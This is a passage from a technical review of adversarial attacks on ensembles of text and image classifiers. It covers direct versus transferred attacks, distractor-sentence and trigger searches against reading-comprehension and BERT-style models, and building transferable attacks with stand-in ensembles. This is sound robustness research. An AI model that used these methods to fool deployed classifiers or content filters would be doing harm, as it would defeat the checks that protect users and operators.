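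Fort and colleagues compared separate training runs of image classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout and three methods that sample new weights close to the trained ones. Samples from all four methods gave predictions similar to the original network's, while separate runs disagreed much more at the same accuracy. The gap was also large on pictures of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. On these pictures, the average divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.034 to 0.155 for the three methods that sampled nearby weights.

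One explanation treats training error as the height of a landscape where each point is a possible set of weights. Each training run starts at a different point and descends into its own valley. Networks in equally deep valleys have the same training error but can make different predictions. Applying a dropout mask to a trained network moves it only a short way within its valley. Training with dropout also pushes the network to give the right answer whichever units are off, so its masked versions tend to make the same predictions.

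*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on three language tasks, classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights fell into separate clusters, with high error on the straight path between the weights of one cluster and those of another. On unfamiliar data, one cluster of MNLI models largely ignored word order, while another relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure. This fits the wide spread on HANS and means separate fine-tuning runs can give more variety than dropout samples from one run.

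How dropout compares with separate training depends on the type of dropout. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (2019) reports that image networks gave more varied predictions when dropout removed whole blocks, channels or layers instead of scattered units, and that some of these ensembles were as diverse as separately trained ones. Even the separately trained networks compared by Fort and colleagues disagreed less than networks with unrelated errors would have. According to a review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), adding members to an ensemble helps less beyond about five.

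### From disagreement to robustness

The members of a seed ensemble do not share all their weaknesses. For example, a sentence with its subject and object swapped can fool one copy of BERT but not another. As a result, an attack built against one member can fail when transferred to another.

The HANS result is much weaker evidence about a direct attack. HANS is a fixed list of sentence pairs that were not chosen by searching for failures in any of these 100 copies. An attacker who searches can ignore every text on which the copies disagree and look for texts they get wrong together, like the passives.

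In a hypothetical attack, an attacker can try 50 altered versions of a review on five copies of a model that decide by majority vote. Suppose 5% of such texts fool every copy, and each of the others has an independent 10% chance of fooling each copy. Two copies then disagree on 17% of the texts, close to the 18% that Sellam and colleagues measured on HANS for models from different pretraining runs. At least one of the 50 texts will fool the majority about 95% of the time, compared with almost 100% for a single copy.

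Now suppose that the 5% of texts that fool every copy behave like all the others. Two copies then disagree on 18% of the texts instead of 17%, but the attack on the ensemble succeeds only 35% of the time. The rate of disagreement is almost the same, so a defender can't use it to tell which of these two ensembles they have.

Disagreement on unaltered texts also does not measure the shared sensitivity ρ, which concerns how the models respond when the input changes. One copy may be right and another wrong because their decision boundaries lie in slightly different places, even if every word substitution pushes both towards the same mistake. Horváth and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks under random noise.

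## Direct attacks on averaged models

Testing how well an ensemble resists attack requires attacking it directly, not just measuring how often its copies disagree. Few researchers have done this with a seed ensemble. The two clearest tests are one from 2014 on images of digits and one from 2017 on questions about short texts. In both, the ensembles lost most or all of their advantage over single models under the main attack, but they kept a substantial lead under one restricted attack on text.

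### Twelve networks that read digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the "wash out" hypothesis with twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Each network used a different random seed for its starting weights, dropout masks and training batches.

Their attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel, then makes each pixel lighter or darker, whichever increases the error, by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). For the direct attack, they designed the images to fool the whole ensemble. For the transferred attack, they targeted one member and ran the resulting images through all twelve.

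| Network and attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One maxout network, direct attack | 89.4% |
| Ensemble of twelve, direct attack | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of twelve, images made for one member | 87.9% |
| One network trained with random noise, direct attack | 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise |
| One network trained on adversarial examples, direct attack | 17.9% |

The direct attack left the ensemble no better than random guessing, which would give an error rate of 90% on ten digits. The ensemble's error rate was 1.7 points higher than the single network's, but this probably means little, because the two networks trained with noise differed by more than that. Training on adversarial examples protected far better than averaging, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

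Attacking a single member was nearly as damaging as attacking the whole ensemble, leaving the ensemble with 12.1% accuracy instead of 8.9%. Most of the examples that fooled one member therefore also fooled the others. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar functions when trained for the same task.

The test was limited to one simple dataset, on which a single network of this kind misclassifies fewer than 1% of unaltered images. It also used a large change of 0.25 per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this size on the grounds that people can still read the digits, but it can hide a moderate benefit from ensembling. Suppose that a typical image needs a change of 0.08 per pixel to fool one network and 0.12 to fool the ensemble. Fooling the ensemble would then take a 50% larger change, but at 0.25 both would fail almost every time. The result therefore rules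 out strong protection at this attack size, but is compatible with the modest gains that the linear model predicts and that Horváth and colleagues certified for small changes.

The attack's use of a single gradient step matters less. An attack that recomputes the gradient after each of several steps would probably find more adversarial images, so the true robust accuracy of both the ensemble and the single network is likely lower than these figures.

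It is also unclear how far a result about images applies to text. Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) argue in *FireBERT* that text classifiers built on BERT are so far from linear that ensembles are worth reconsidering. This objection is reasonable, and it makes direct attacks on text ensembles more important.

### Distracting a reading-comprehension system

Jia and Liang (2017) report the most informative attack of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They attacked sixteen systems that answer questions about a paragraph, using SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a phrase from the paragraph.

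Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of a paragraph rather than replacing words, because changing one word of a paragraph can change the answer. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF models, a leading type of system at the time, correctly answered "John Elway". After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

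They wrote four procedures for producing such sentences. The main one, AddSent, works as follows.

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. Nouns and adjectives become antonyms, and names and numbers become similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
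3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result says that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the system under attack and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent skips this step and adds an approved sentence at random, so it does not adapt to the system.

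AddAny searches much more extensively and ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that gives the lowest expected score under the system's own output probabilities. If three passes over the ten positions fail, it adds four more starting sequences and makes up to three more passes. The search can take thousands of queries per question. AddCommon is the same search without the question's words.

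When used against an ensemble, AddSent, AddAny and AddCommon are direct attacks because they choose the added text by querying the ensemble itself.

The added sentences rarely changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the AddSent texts that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one in which the new sentence could be read as answering the question. They found none in 100 AddAny texts. People scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent score counts the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so ordinary mistakes account for much of the drop.

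### What the ensembles gained

Five of the systems had both single and ensemble versions. According to *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), which introduced BiDAF, its ensemble consists of 12 training runs with identical architecture and settings and gives the answer with the highest total confidence, so it is effectively a seed ensemble. The Match-LSTM ensemble also combines models of a single type, according to *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016). Jia and Liang do not explain how the other three ensembles were built, so the average over all five may reflect some differences besides the seed.

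The scores below are F1 scores averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen questions. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway", for example, the answer "Elway" scores about 67 out of 100. Each cell shows the single model's score and then the ensemble's.

| System | No attack | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 → 75.4 | 27.3 → 29.4 | 39.0 → 41.8 |
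| BiDAF | 75.5 → 80.0 | 34.3 → 34.2 | 45.7 → 46.9 |
| ReasoNet | 78.2 → 81.1 | 39.4 → 39.4 | 50.3 → 49.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 → 79.1 | 46.6 → 46.2 | 56.0 → 55.3 |
| SEDT | 76.9 → 80.1 | 33.9 → 35.0 | 44.8 → 46.5 |
| Average gain | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ensembling raised the score on unaltered text for all five systems, by 3.0 points on average. Under AddSent the average gain was 0.5 points, and three of the five systems had no gain or a slight loss. A gain this small may be due to chance. If exactly one of two systems is right on 15% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.2 points.

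Most of the gain also disappeared under AddOneSent, which adds a sentence without searching for one that fools the model, so the added sentences did not have to be tailored to an ensemble to defeat it. Most of the systems tended to choose an answer from whichever sentence shared the most words with the question, and averaging cannot remove a tendency that all the members have.

The simplest system in the study had the same weakness. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text without a neural network. AddSent lowered its score from 50.4 to 23.2, a loss of 54%, compared with 57% for the BiDAF ensemble. Since such different systems share the weakness, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

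Averaging did remove some errors particular to individual models. BiDAF chooses the start and end of its answer separately, so if it places only the end in the added distracting sentence, the answer can run to dozens of words. Answers of more than 29 words made up 5.0% of the single model's failures under AddSent and only 1.6% of the ensemble's. But in 96.6% of failures across the four systems Jia and Liang studied most closely, the model took its answer from the added sentence, and the ensembles helped very little with those failures.

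Architecture mattered more than the number of models averaged. A single Mnemonic Reader scored 46.6 under AddSent, 12.4 points more than the ensemble of twelve BiDAF models, and only 1.5 points less on unaltered text. Jia and Liang suggest that one of the Mnemonic Reader's layers helps it find all the evidence for the right answer by relating distant parts of a paragraph to each other.

Training on adversarial examples made an even larger difference, but most of the gain disappeared when the attack changed. A BiDAF model trained partly on paragraphs with added adversarial sentences, which crowd workers had not corrected, scored 70.4 under AddSent, compared with 34.8 for a normally trained model. When Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the score fell to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the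 usual fake answers.

### An exception when the attacker has fewer words

Jia and Liang ran AddAny and AddCommon only on Match-LSTM and BiDAF, because those attacks need the system's probabilities and not all of the other systems supplied them. The two attacks differ only in whether the search may use words from the question, but their results on ensembles were very different.

| Attack | Match-LSTM, single → ensemble | BiDAF, single → ensemble |
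|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 → 75.4 | 75.5 → 80.0 |
| AddAny | 7.6 → 11.7 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 → 51.0 | 41.7 → 52.6 |

When the attack could use the question's words, the ensembles did about as badly as the single models. The Match-LSTM ensemble scored 4.1 points more than its single version, about the same lead as on unaltered text, and the BiDAF ensemble scored 2.1 points less than its single version. When the attack could not use those words, the Match-LSTM and BiDAF ensembles led by 12.1 and 10.9 points. They already led by 4.0 and 4.5 points on unaltered text, so ordinary accuracy explains part of these leads but not the remaining 8.1 and 6.4 points.

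This fits the distinction between shared and private weaknesses. Words from the question probably cause errors in every copy, so a search that can use them soon finds a text that works against all the copies. When sequences of common words unrelated to the question work, it is presumably because of oddities in how a particular copy processes them. These oddities differ from run to run, so it is harder to find a text that exploits those of most copies at once. The ensemble in the earlier four-swap example was safe for the same reason once the attacker had lost swap D.

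The ensembles' lead might shrink if the search ran longer. AddCommon tries only 20 words at each position in each pass and stops after six passes even if it has not succeeded, so it may have missed adversarial texts for some of the questions that the ensemble still answered correctly. Even with this limited search, AddCommon took more than 24 points from each ensemble.

### The same ensembles with texts made for another model

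Jia and Liang also tested the texts made for each system on the others. The table gives the results for AddAny. The rows list the systems the search attacked, and the columns list the systems that then answered the questions.

| Texts made for | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
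| BiDAF, single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

When the search was run directly against the Match-LSTM ensemble, the ensemble scored 11.7, only 4.1 points above the single model's 7.6. The ensemble scored 54.1 on the texts made to attack the single model, so testing it only on those texts would have suggested that ensembling added 46.5 points of robustness. For BiDAF, the same test would have suggested a gain of 41.6 points, but under direct attack the ensemble scored 2.1 points lower than the single model.

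The gap was much smaller for AddSent. Texts made for the single Match-LSTM model left its ensemble at 33.4, compared with 29.4 under direct attack, and the figures for BiDAF were 37.4 and 34.2. AddSent chooses from at most a handful of sentences per question, and most of them distract most systems, so tailoring the choice to a particular model adds little. AddAny can choose from a vast number of word sequences, so it can fit its text closely to one model, but that text then loses much of its effect on any other. The more freedom an attack has, the more a transferred test is likely to overstate an ensemble's robustness.

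The AddAny results also show that texts made to fool an ensemble work better against other models. Texts made for the Match-LSTM ensemble lowered the scores of the two BiDAF systems by six to seven points more than texts made for the single Match-LSTM model. Texts made for the BiDAF ensemble lowered Match-LSTM's scores by nine to ten points more than texts made for single BiDAF. A search that has to fool twelve copies at once cannot rely on the quirks of one, so it tends to find weaknesses that a different architecture shares. Attackers can exploit this. *SEP-Attack* (2026), for example, uses an ensemble of text classifiers as a stand-in for a target that the attacker cannot search directly.

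Mein and colleagues found a similar contrast with BERT. They used TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, to make adversarial texts for an existing classifier, whose accuracy on these texts was 2.9% for MNLI and 0.2% for film reviews. They then fine-tuned a new copy of BERT on the original data with their own training code, and it scored 50.1% and 82.7% on the same texts. They concluded that retuning "addresses the problem by itself" for ready-made adversarial film reviews. But the new copy is the same kind of model as the original classifier, so a direct attack would probably defeat it too.

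Results for one of their defences, which trains BERT on altered texts, support this suspicion. The trained model scored 80.0% on the ready-made MNLI texts, but only 31.6% when TextFooler attacked it directly. The two tests used different samples of MNLI, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### People against a set of seeds

Human attackers have also written texts against models that differed only in their seeds. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to fool models at the MNLI task, which is to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker received a short passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. An example counted only if at least two other people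 agreed on the correct label.

In one example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike weapons that act at a distance. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. This contradicts the passage, but the model classified it as implied.

In the first round, the workers tried to fool a single BERT model. For the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers could not learn to exploit the faults of one copy. They call this an ensemble, but they never combined the copies' answers, so a sentence had to fool only the copy picked for that turn.

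The workers needed more attempts in the later rounds, and the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. This does not show that varying the seed helped, because the later rounds also used RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, and Nie and colleagues trained it on more data, including the examples from earlier rounds. The limit on attempts also rose from five to ten, and the third round used a wider range of passages.

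On the finished test sets, RoBERTa got 19.3% of the second round's examples right and 20.4% of the third's, while guessing would give about 33%. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that these scores are above zero because each model was only one of several copies, trained with different seeds, that the workers had faced.

The scores include some examples written against the tested copy itself, which it necessarily gets wrong. On examples written against the other copies, its second-round accuracy would be about 29% if there were three copies in total and about 21% if there were ten. In both cases, more than 70% of the sentences that fooled one copy also fooled another. A majority vote would not have improved accuracy much. If every copy scored 19.3%, the vote could be right on at most about 39% of the examples, by the same calculation as for HANS.

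Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses of the whole class of models. Some of these weaknesses also appeared in BERT. A BERT model trained on neither round's examples scored 28.9% on the second round and 28.8% on the third, better than the RoBERTa models that the workers had tried to fool but still below chance.

These examples differ from the adversarial texts discussed so far because the workers wrote new sentences instead of altering existing ones. Without an original to compare, it is hard to tell whether a sentence exploits a quirk of the model or is simply difficult. *Beat the AI* (2020) has the same problem. In that study, people wrote questions to defeat one of three reading-comprehension models: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. The researchers then tested the questions on ten retrained copies of the targeted model that differed only in starting weights and batch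 order. The original models had answered none of the questions exactly right, while the copies averaged 10.7% for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa. But another person's answer matched the expected one exactly only about 60% of the time, so some of the shared failures probably reflect hard or ambiguous questions.

### Ensembles of pretrained models

The BiDAF and Match-LSTM ensembles predate BERT, whereas modern text classifiers start from pretrained models. Direct attacks on seed ensembles of pretrained models appear to be very rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026, apart from an occasional plain ensemble used as a baseline for another defence. One reason to expect such ensembles to do no better than the older ones is that their members usually share a pretraining run, and so have more in common than networks trained separately from the start.

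The closest published evidence is *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a test set that Wang, Xu and colleagues built by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They followed the setup of Nie and colleagues but don't say how the members of the ensemble differed. They report success rates only as an average over the three systems.

On sentences from film reviews, TextFooler's average success rate against BERT, RoBERTa and the ensemble was 95.4%. Even if it fooled BERT and RoBERTa every time, it must have fooled the ensemble at least 86% of the time to reach that average, so the ensemble's robust accuracy was at most about 14%. For most of the other attacks and tasks, the average is too low to give a useful limit.

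That 86% includes many invalid texts. Wang and colleagues discarded 64% of TextFooler's successes on these sentences because the texts did not also fool the other two systems. They discarded another 11%, mainly because the attack had changed too many words. Annotators then rejected almost two thirds of what remained because they disagreed about the label or because the label had changed. A direct attack limited to valid texts would have succeeded less often against both the ensemble and the single models.

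The finished test set also shows that a text that fools an ensemble may not fool a newly fine-tuned copy of the same model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another RoBERTa with a different seed. Its average score was 91.4 on the ordinary version of the tasks and 50.2 on the adversarial version, which also includes examples written by people. On the texts TextFooler produced, it was right 57% of the time, although every one had fooled a RoBERTa model and the RoBERTa ensemble. Many of these texts probably lay just past the decision boundaries of the systems they were tested on, and a new seed moves the boundary enough for the new model to classify some of them correctly.

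Recent studies found similar limits in other kinds of ensemble. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) combines different spam detectors. Rules that required most or all detectors to agree were easier to disrupt, because altered messages exploited weaknesses the detectors shared. Letting a minority of detectors flag a message worked best, but presumably also blocks more legitimate messages. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take images as well as text, the least robust image encoder limited the robustness of the whole ensemble, even under strong attacks.

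*Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a more favourable result. On Twitter data, ensembles whose classifiers represented words with different numbers of dimensions did much better under attack than a single classifier. However, the study seems to have used adversarial texts made against individual classifiers. Such texts were a very poor measure of the robustness of the BiDAF and Match-LSTM ensembles, so the result is weak evidence about a direct attack.

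The computation needed to query many models may be one reason for the lack of direct tests. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) applies TextFooler to an ensemble that runs one model on many partly masked versions of a text. Finding the most important words by querying the whole ensemble would have taken too much computation, so the paper uses the underlying model to find them and assumes that the same words matter to the ensemble. The attack therefore relies partly on transfer from the underlying model to the ensemble.

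A small seed ensemble would take much less computation to attack. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 trial texts to attack BERT on a short film review. If a direct attack on five fine-tuned copies needed the same number of trials, it would take 830 model runs per review, or 830,000 for a test set of 1,000 reviews. An ordinary research group could easily run that many.

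## Do adversarial texts made for one model fool another?

Adversarial texts made for one classifier often fool another, especially if the second is a retrained copy of the first. In the largest comparison of text classifiers, some copies that differed only in their random starting weights misclassified half to two thirds of the adversarial texts made for each other. At those rates, many texts made for one member of an ensemble will fool enough of the others to make the majority vote wrong. A failure to transfer is weak evidence that the second classifier is robust, because a direct attack on it can usually find other texts that fool it.

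### Sixty-three classifiers

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 classifiers to sort AG News stories into four topics and to label film reviews as positive or negative. Sixty were older types of network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect short patterns of neighbouring words, LSTMs process a text one word at a time, and BiLSTMs do so in both directions. These networks varied in depth, input (words or characters) and embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The other three were BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

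Yuan and colleagues used two word-substitution attacks, both with synonyms from WordNet. PWWS is a greedy search that replaces the most influential words first, and GA is a genetic algorithm. They attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts, picked 500 of the successful adversarial examples at random and ran them through the other classifiers.

Some models are easier to fool than others, whichever model the texts were made for. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each classifier with the same settings but different random initialisation, attacked one and tested the texts on the other. This gave each classifier's base transfer rate, from which they subtracted the rate for texts made against other kinds of model. In their example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has one of 60%. Texts made for model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. C is the better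 stand-in for B, because its rate is 10 points below B's base rate and 20 points below A's.

The table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, when the two models differ in one respect. Tokenisation is how a model splits text into units such as words or characters.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
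| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column. A seed ensemble's members share all four properties, so adversarial texts transfer between them at the full base rate. The small figures for GA mean that its texts fooled different kinds of model almost as often as they fooled models of the same kind. They don't show whether its texts transferred well or badly overall.

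Yuan and colleagues also averaged the transfer rates within and between classes of model. These are the results for PWWS on AG News.

| Texts made for | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts made for the BERT family fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as texts made for LSTMs fooled the BERT family. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so swapping a few does less damage. In a headline beginning "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", most word-based networks reacted strongly when "depot" replaced "Storage", but the BERT models hardly reacted.

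The within-class rates also reflect differences other than the seed. The 44.8% for LSTMs averages over pairs that may differ in depth, embedding and tokenisation, and the BERT family consists of three separately pretrained models. Two copies that differ only in their seeds should therefore share more adversarial examples than these averages suggest, and the study's grid of all model pairs supports this. Where the grid pairs a configuration with itself, the rate must come from two separate copies, since every text had already fooled the model it was made for. The transfer rates for these pairs are 69% for a two-layer BiLSTM, 67% for a four-layer CNN and 53% for a one-layer BiLSTM, all of which take whole words as input.

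Sharing a pretrained component also seems to help adversarial texts transfer. The highest within-group average, 67.9%, was for networks that used embeddings from ELMo, a pretrained language model, even though their architectures and depths differed. Fine-tuned copies of BERT share nearly all their starting weights, yet the TextFooler examples that Mein and colleagues tried on a newly tuned BERT fooled it only about 17% of the time on film reviews and 50% on MNLI. The transfer rate depends on the attack and the task as well as on the models.

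### From one member to a majority vote

Suppose that five models vote on a two-class task and an attacker has a text that fools the first. To win the vote, the text must also fool at least two of the other four. If it fools each of them independently with probability 0.45, close to the within-class rates above, then

- it fools none of the four with probability 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.092
- it fools exactly one with probability 4 × 0.45 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.299

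and it wins the vote with probability 1 − 0.092 − 0.299 ≈ 0.61. The text is more likely than not to fail against any one of the other members, but it beats the ensemble 61% of the time because the attacker starts with one vote already won.

Whether a text fools one model is unlikely to be independent of whether it fools another, because some texts exploit weaknesses that most models share and others exploit a quirk of one model. The next table keeps the average transfer rate at 45% but varies how much the rate differs from text to text.

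| Chance of fooling each other member | Wins among 5 voters | Wins among 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 45% for every text | 61% | 18% |
| 80% for half the texts, 10% for the rest | 51% | 50% |
| 100% for 45% of texts, 0% for the rest | 45% | 45% |

With five voters, correlation helps the defender slightly, because texts that fool every voter fool more of them than the attack requires. Correlation also makes adding members nearly useless. If the members fail independently, going from 5 voters to 101 cuts the attacker's success from 61% to 18%, but with the correlated failures in the second row, it barely changes. Under a direct attack, correlation hurts the defender, as in the earlier example with 50 altered texts.

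The result also depends heavily on the transfer rate. If failures are independent, the attacker wins the majority vote of five members on 89% of texts when the transfer rate is 67%, but on only 14% when it is 17%. Below a transfer rate of about 23%, correlation between failures helps the attacker rather than hurting. At 10%, for example, the attacker would win on 5% of texts with independent failures and 10% with complete correlation. On a task with more than two labels, such as AG News, the fooled members may also split their votes between different wrong answers, which makes the attack harder.

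### Texts fitted closely to one model

Jin and colleagues measured how well TextFooler's examples transfer between architectures, using IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as MNLI. InferSent and ESIM are two older networks for that task. The table shows each model's accuracy on the transferred texts and under direct attack.

| Task and model | Unaltered texts | Texts made for the other two models | Direct attack |
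|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89.2% | 74.9% (LSTM), 84.1% (BERT) | 0.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% (CNN), 85.1% (BERT) | 0.3% |
| IMDB, BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% (CNN), 87.9% (LSTM) | 13.6% |
| SNLI, InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% (ESIM), 58.2% (BERT) | 3.5% |
| SNLI, ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% (InferSent), 54.6% (BERT) | 5.1% |
| SNLI, BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% (InferSent), 59.3% (ESIM) | 4.0% |

The transfer rate is 100% minus the accuracy in the third column, so it was 10% to 25% on IMDB and 32% to 51% on SNLI. Even these figures include some mistakes that the second model would have made anyway. BERT did almost as well on the texts made for the CNN as on unaltered reviews. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* cites 84.9% and 90.2% from these results as attack success rates, but they are the accuracies of the LSTM and BERT on the texts made for the CNN, which fooled them 15.1% and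 9.8% of the time.

A model may be easy to attack directly even if few adversarial texts made for other models fool it. The LSTM correctly classified about 85% of the reviews altered to fool the CNN or BERT, but TextFooler could fool it on nearly every review by searching against the LSTM itself.

One reason texts fail to transfer is that TextFooler stops as soon as it changes the target model's prediction. In the linear model described earlier, with ρ = 0.5 and equal margins, a change just large enough to flip one model's prediction moves another only halfway to its decision boundary, so the text doesn't transfer. A change twice as large in the same direction would flip both.

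Transfer may be higher on SNLI because the altered sentences average 8 words, compared with 215 for an IMDB review, so each swap changes a larger part of the text. Swaps that change the meaning probably contribute too. In Jin and colleagues' tests, raters gave the altered and original versions the same label in 85% of SNLI cases, compared with 92% for short film reviews. If a swap changes the correct label, several good models will change their answers together, and this will count as a shared mistake in the transfer rate.

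Attacks that cannot adapt to each text tend to exploit more general weaknesses. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for triggers, short sequences of words that cause errors when added to any input. The search starts with a repeated word such as "the", uses the gradient over a batch of examples to pick better words, and repeats this step until the trigger stops improving.

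Wallace and colleagues looked for single words that would cause errors when put in front of the second sentence of each SNLI pair. They searched against two models together and tested the words on a third with different embeddings. "Nobody" lowered the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the first sentence implies the second. That word can change what a sentence means, but "championship" also brought accuracy below 1% on all three models. Added words were much less effective on contradictions, where the five best lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of only 19 points.

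*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text generator to find triggers that read more like ordinary English, such as "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Triggers made for an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. Triggers also transferred between LSTMs trained on different collections of film reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

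These losses are larger than most in the TextFooler experiment on IMDB. The comparison is rough because triggers add words instead of replacing them and the texts differ in length. Still, a trigger has to work on thousands of inputs, so it cannot depend on how one model processes one sentence.

### Attacking several stand-ins at once

An attacker who cannot query the target can train several models of their own and search for texts that fool them all. The linear model shows why this helps. The average gradient of K stand-ins is the shared part s plus an average of their private parts, and only s affects a new model in a predictable way. Moving a distance ε against this average gradient lowers the new model's margin by

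ερ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

At ρ = 0.5, an attack built on one stand-in has 50% of the effect of a direct attack on the new model. Two stand-ins raise this to 58% and six to 65%. The limit is 71%, so six give about three quarters of the possible gain over one. The same formula applies when the target is an ensemble of new seeds. For a very large ensemble, a direct attack also has a limit of 71%, so an attacker with enough private copies could do nearly as well without querying the target. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves a related result for linear models, in which transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are.

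Attacks on text show a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of two to seven classifiers and attacked the average. A genetic algorithm chose the models, favouring groups in which each potential target had at least one member whose adversarial examples transferred well to it. One group of six for AG News contained two LSTMs, a BiLSTM, two CNNs and RoBERTa, and the first five used four kinds of input embedding between them. In some cases, texts made against such ensembles fooled other models more often than texts made for another copy of the target did on average. The gains slowed beyond six members.

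The stand-in models should be varied because the search exploits weaknesses they share. If they are all CNNs that read whole words, some of those weaknesses may be specific to such CNNs. Mixing architectures and tokenisation schemes steers the search towards weaknesses that an unfamiliar model is more likely to share. Yuan and colleagues derived word-replacement rules from an ensemble, and some texts produced with those rules fooled all 63 classifiers.

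Making triggers with two models that differ only in their random seed can also help them transfer. Wallace and colleagues made triggers meant to make a reading-comprehension model give a chosen answer, such as "new york" for every question beginning with "where". They made one set with a single BiDAF model and another with two BiDAF models trained from different seeds, then tried both sets on three other models. For "why" questions, both searches found the same trigger. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the average success rate on the other models rose from 15% to 21% with the second seed, although it fell in two of the nine combinations of question type and model. On BiDAF itself, the average fell from 46% to 39%.

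Even these triggers contained words that helped only against the attacked model, BiDAF. When Wallace and colleagues removed words from the triggers, success against BiDAF always fell, but the best shortened versions worked better than the full ones against the model with ELMo embeddings. On "why" questions, that model gave the attacker's answer 73% of the time, up from 50%.

Outside ordinary text, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports how often changing ten bytes of a file fooled a file-type classifier. Direct attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. Attacks made using one copy of the classifier with a different seed succeeded 35% of the time, but using more copies brought the rate close to that of the direct attack.

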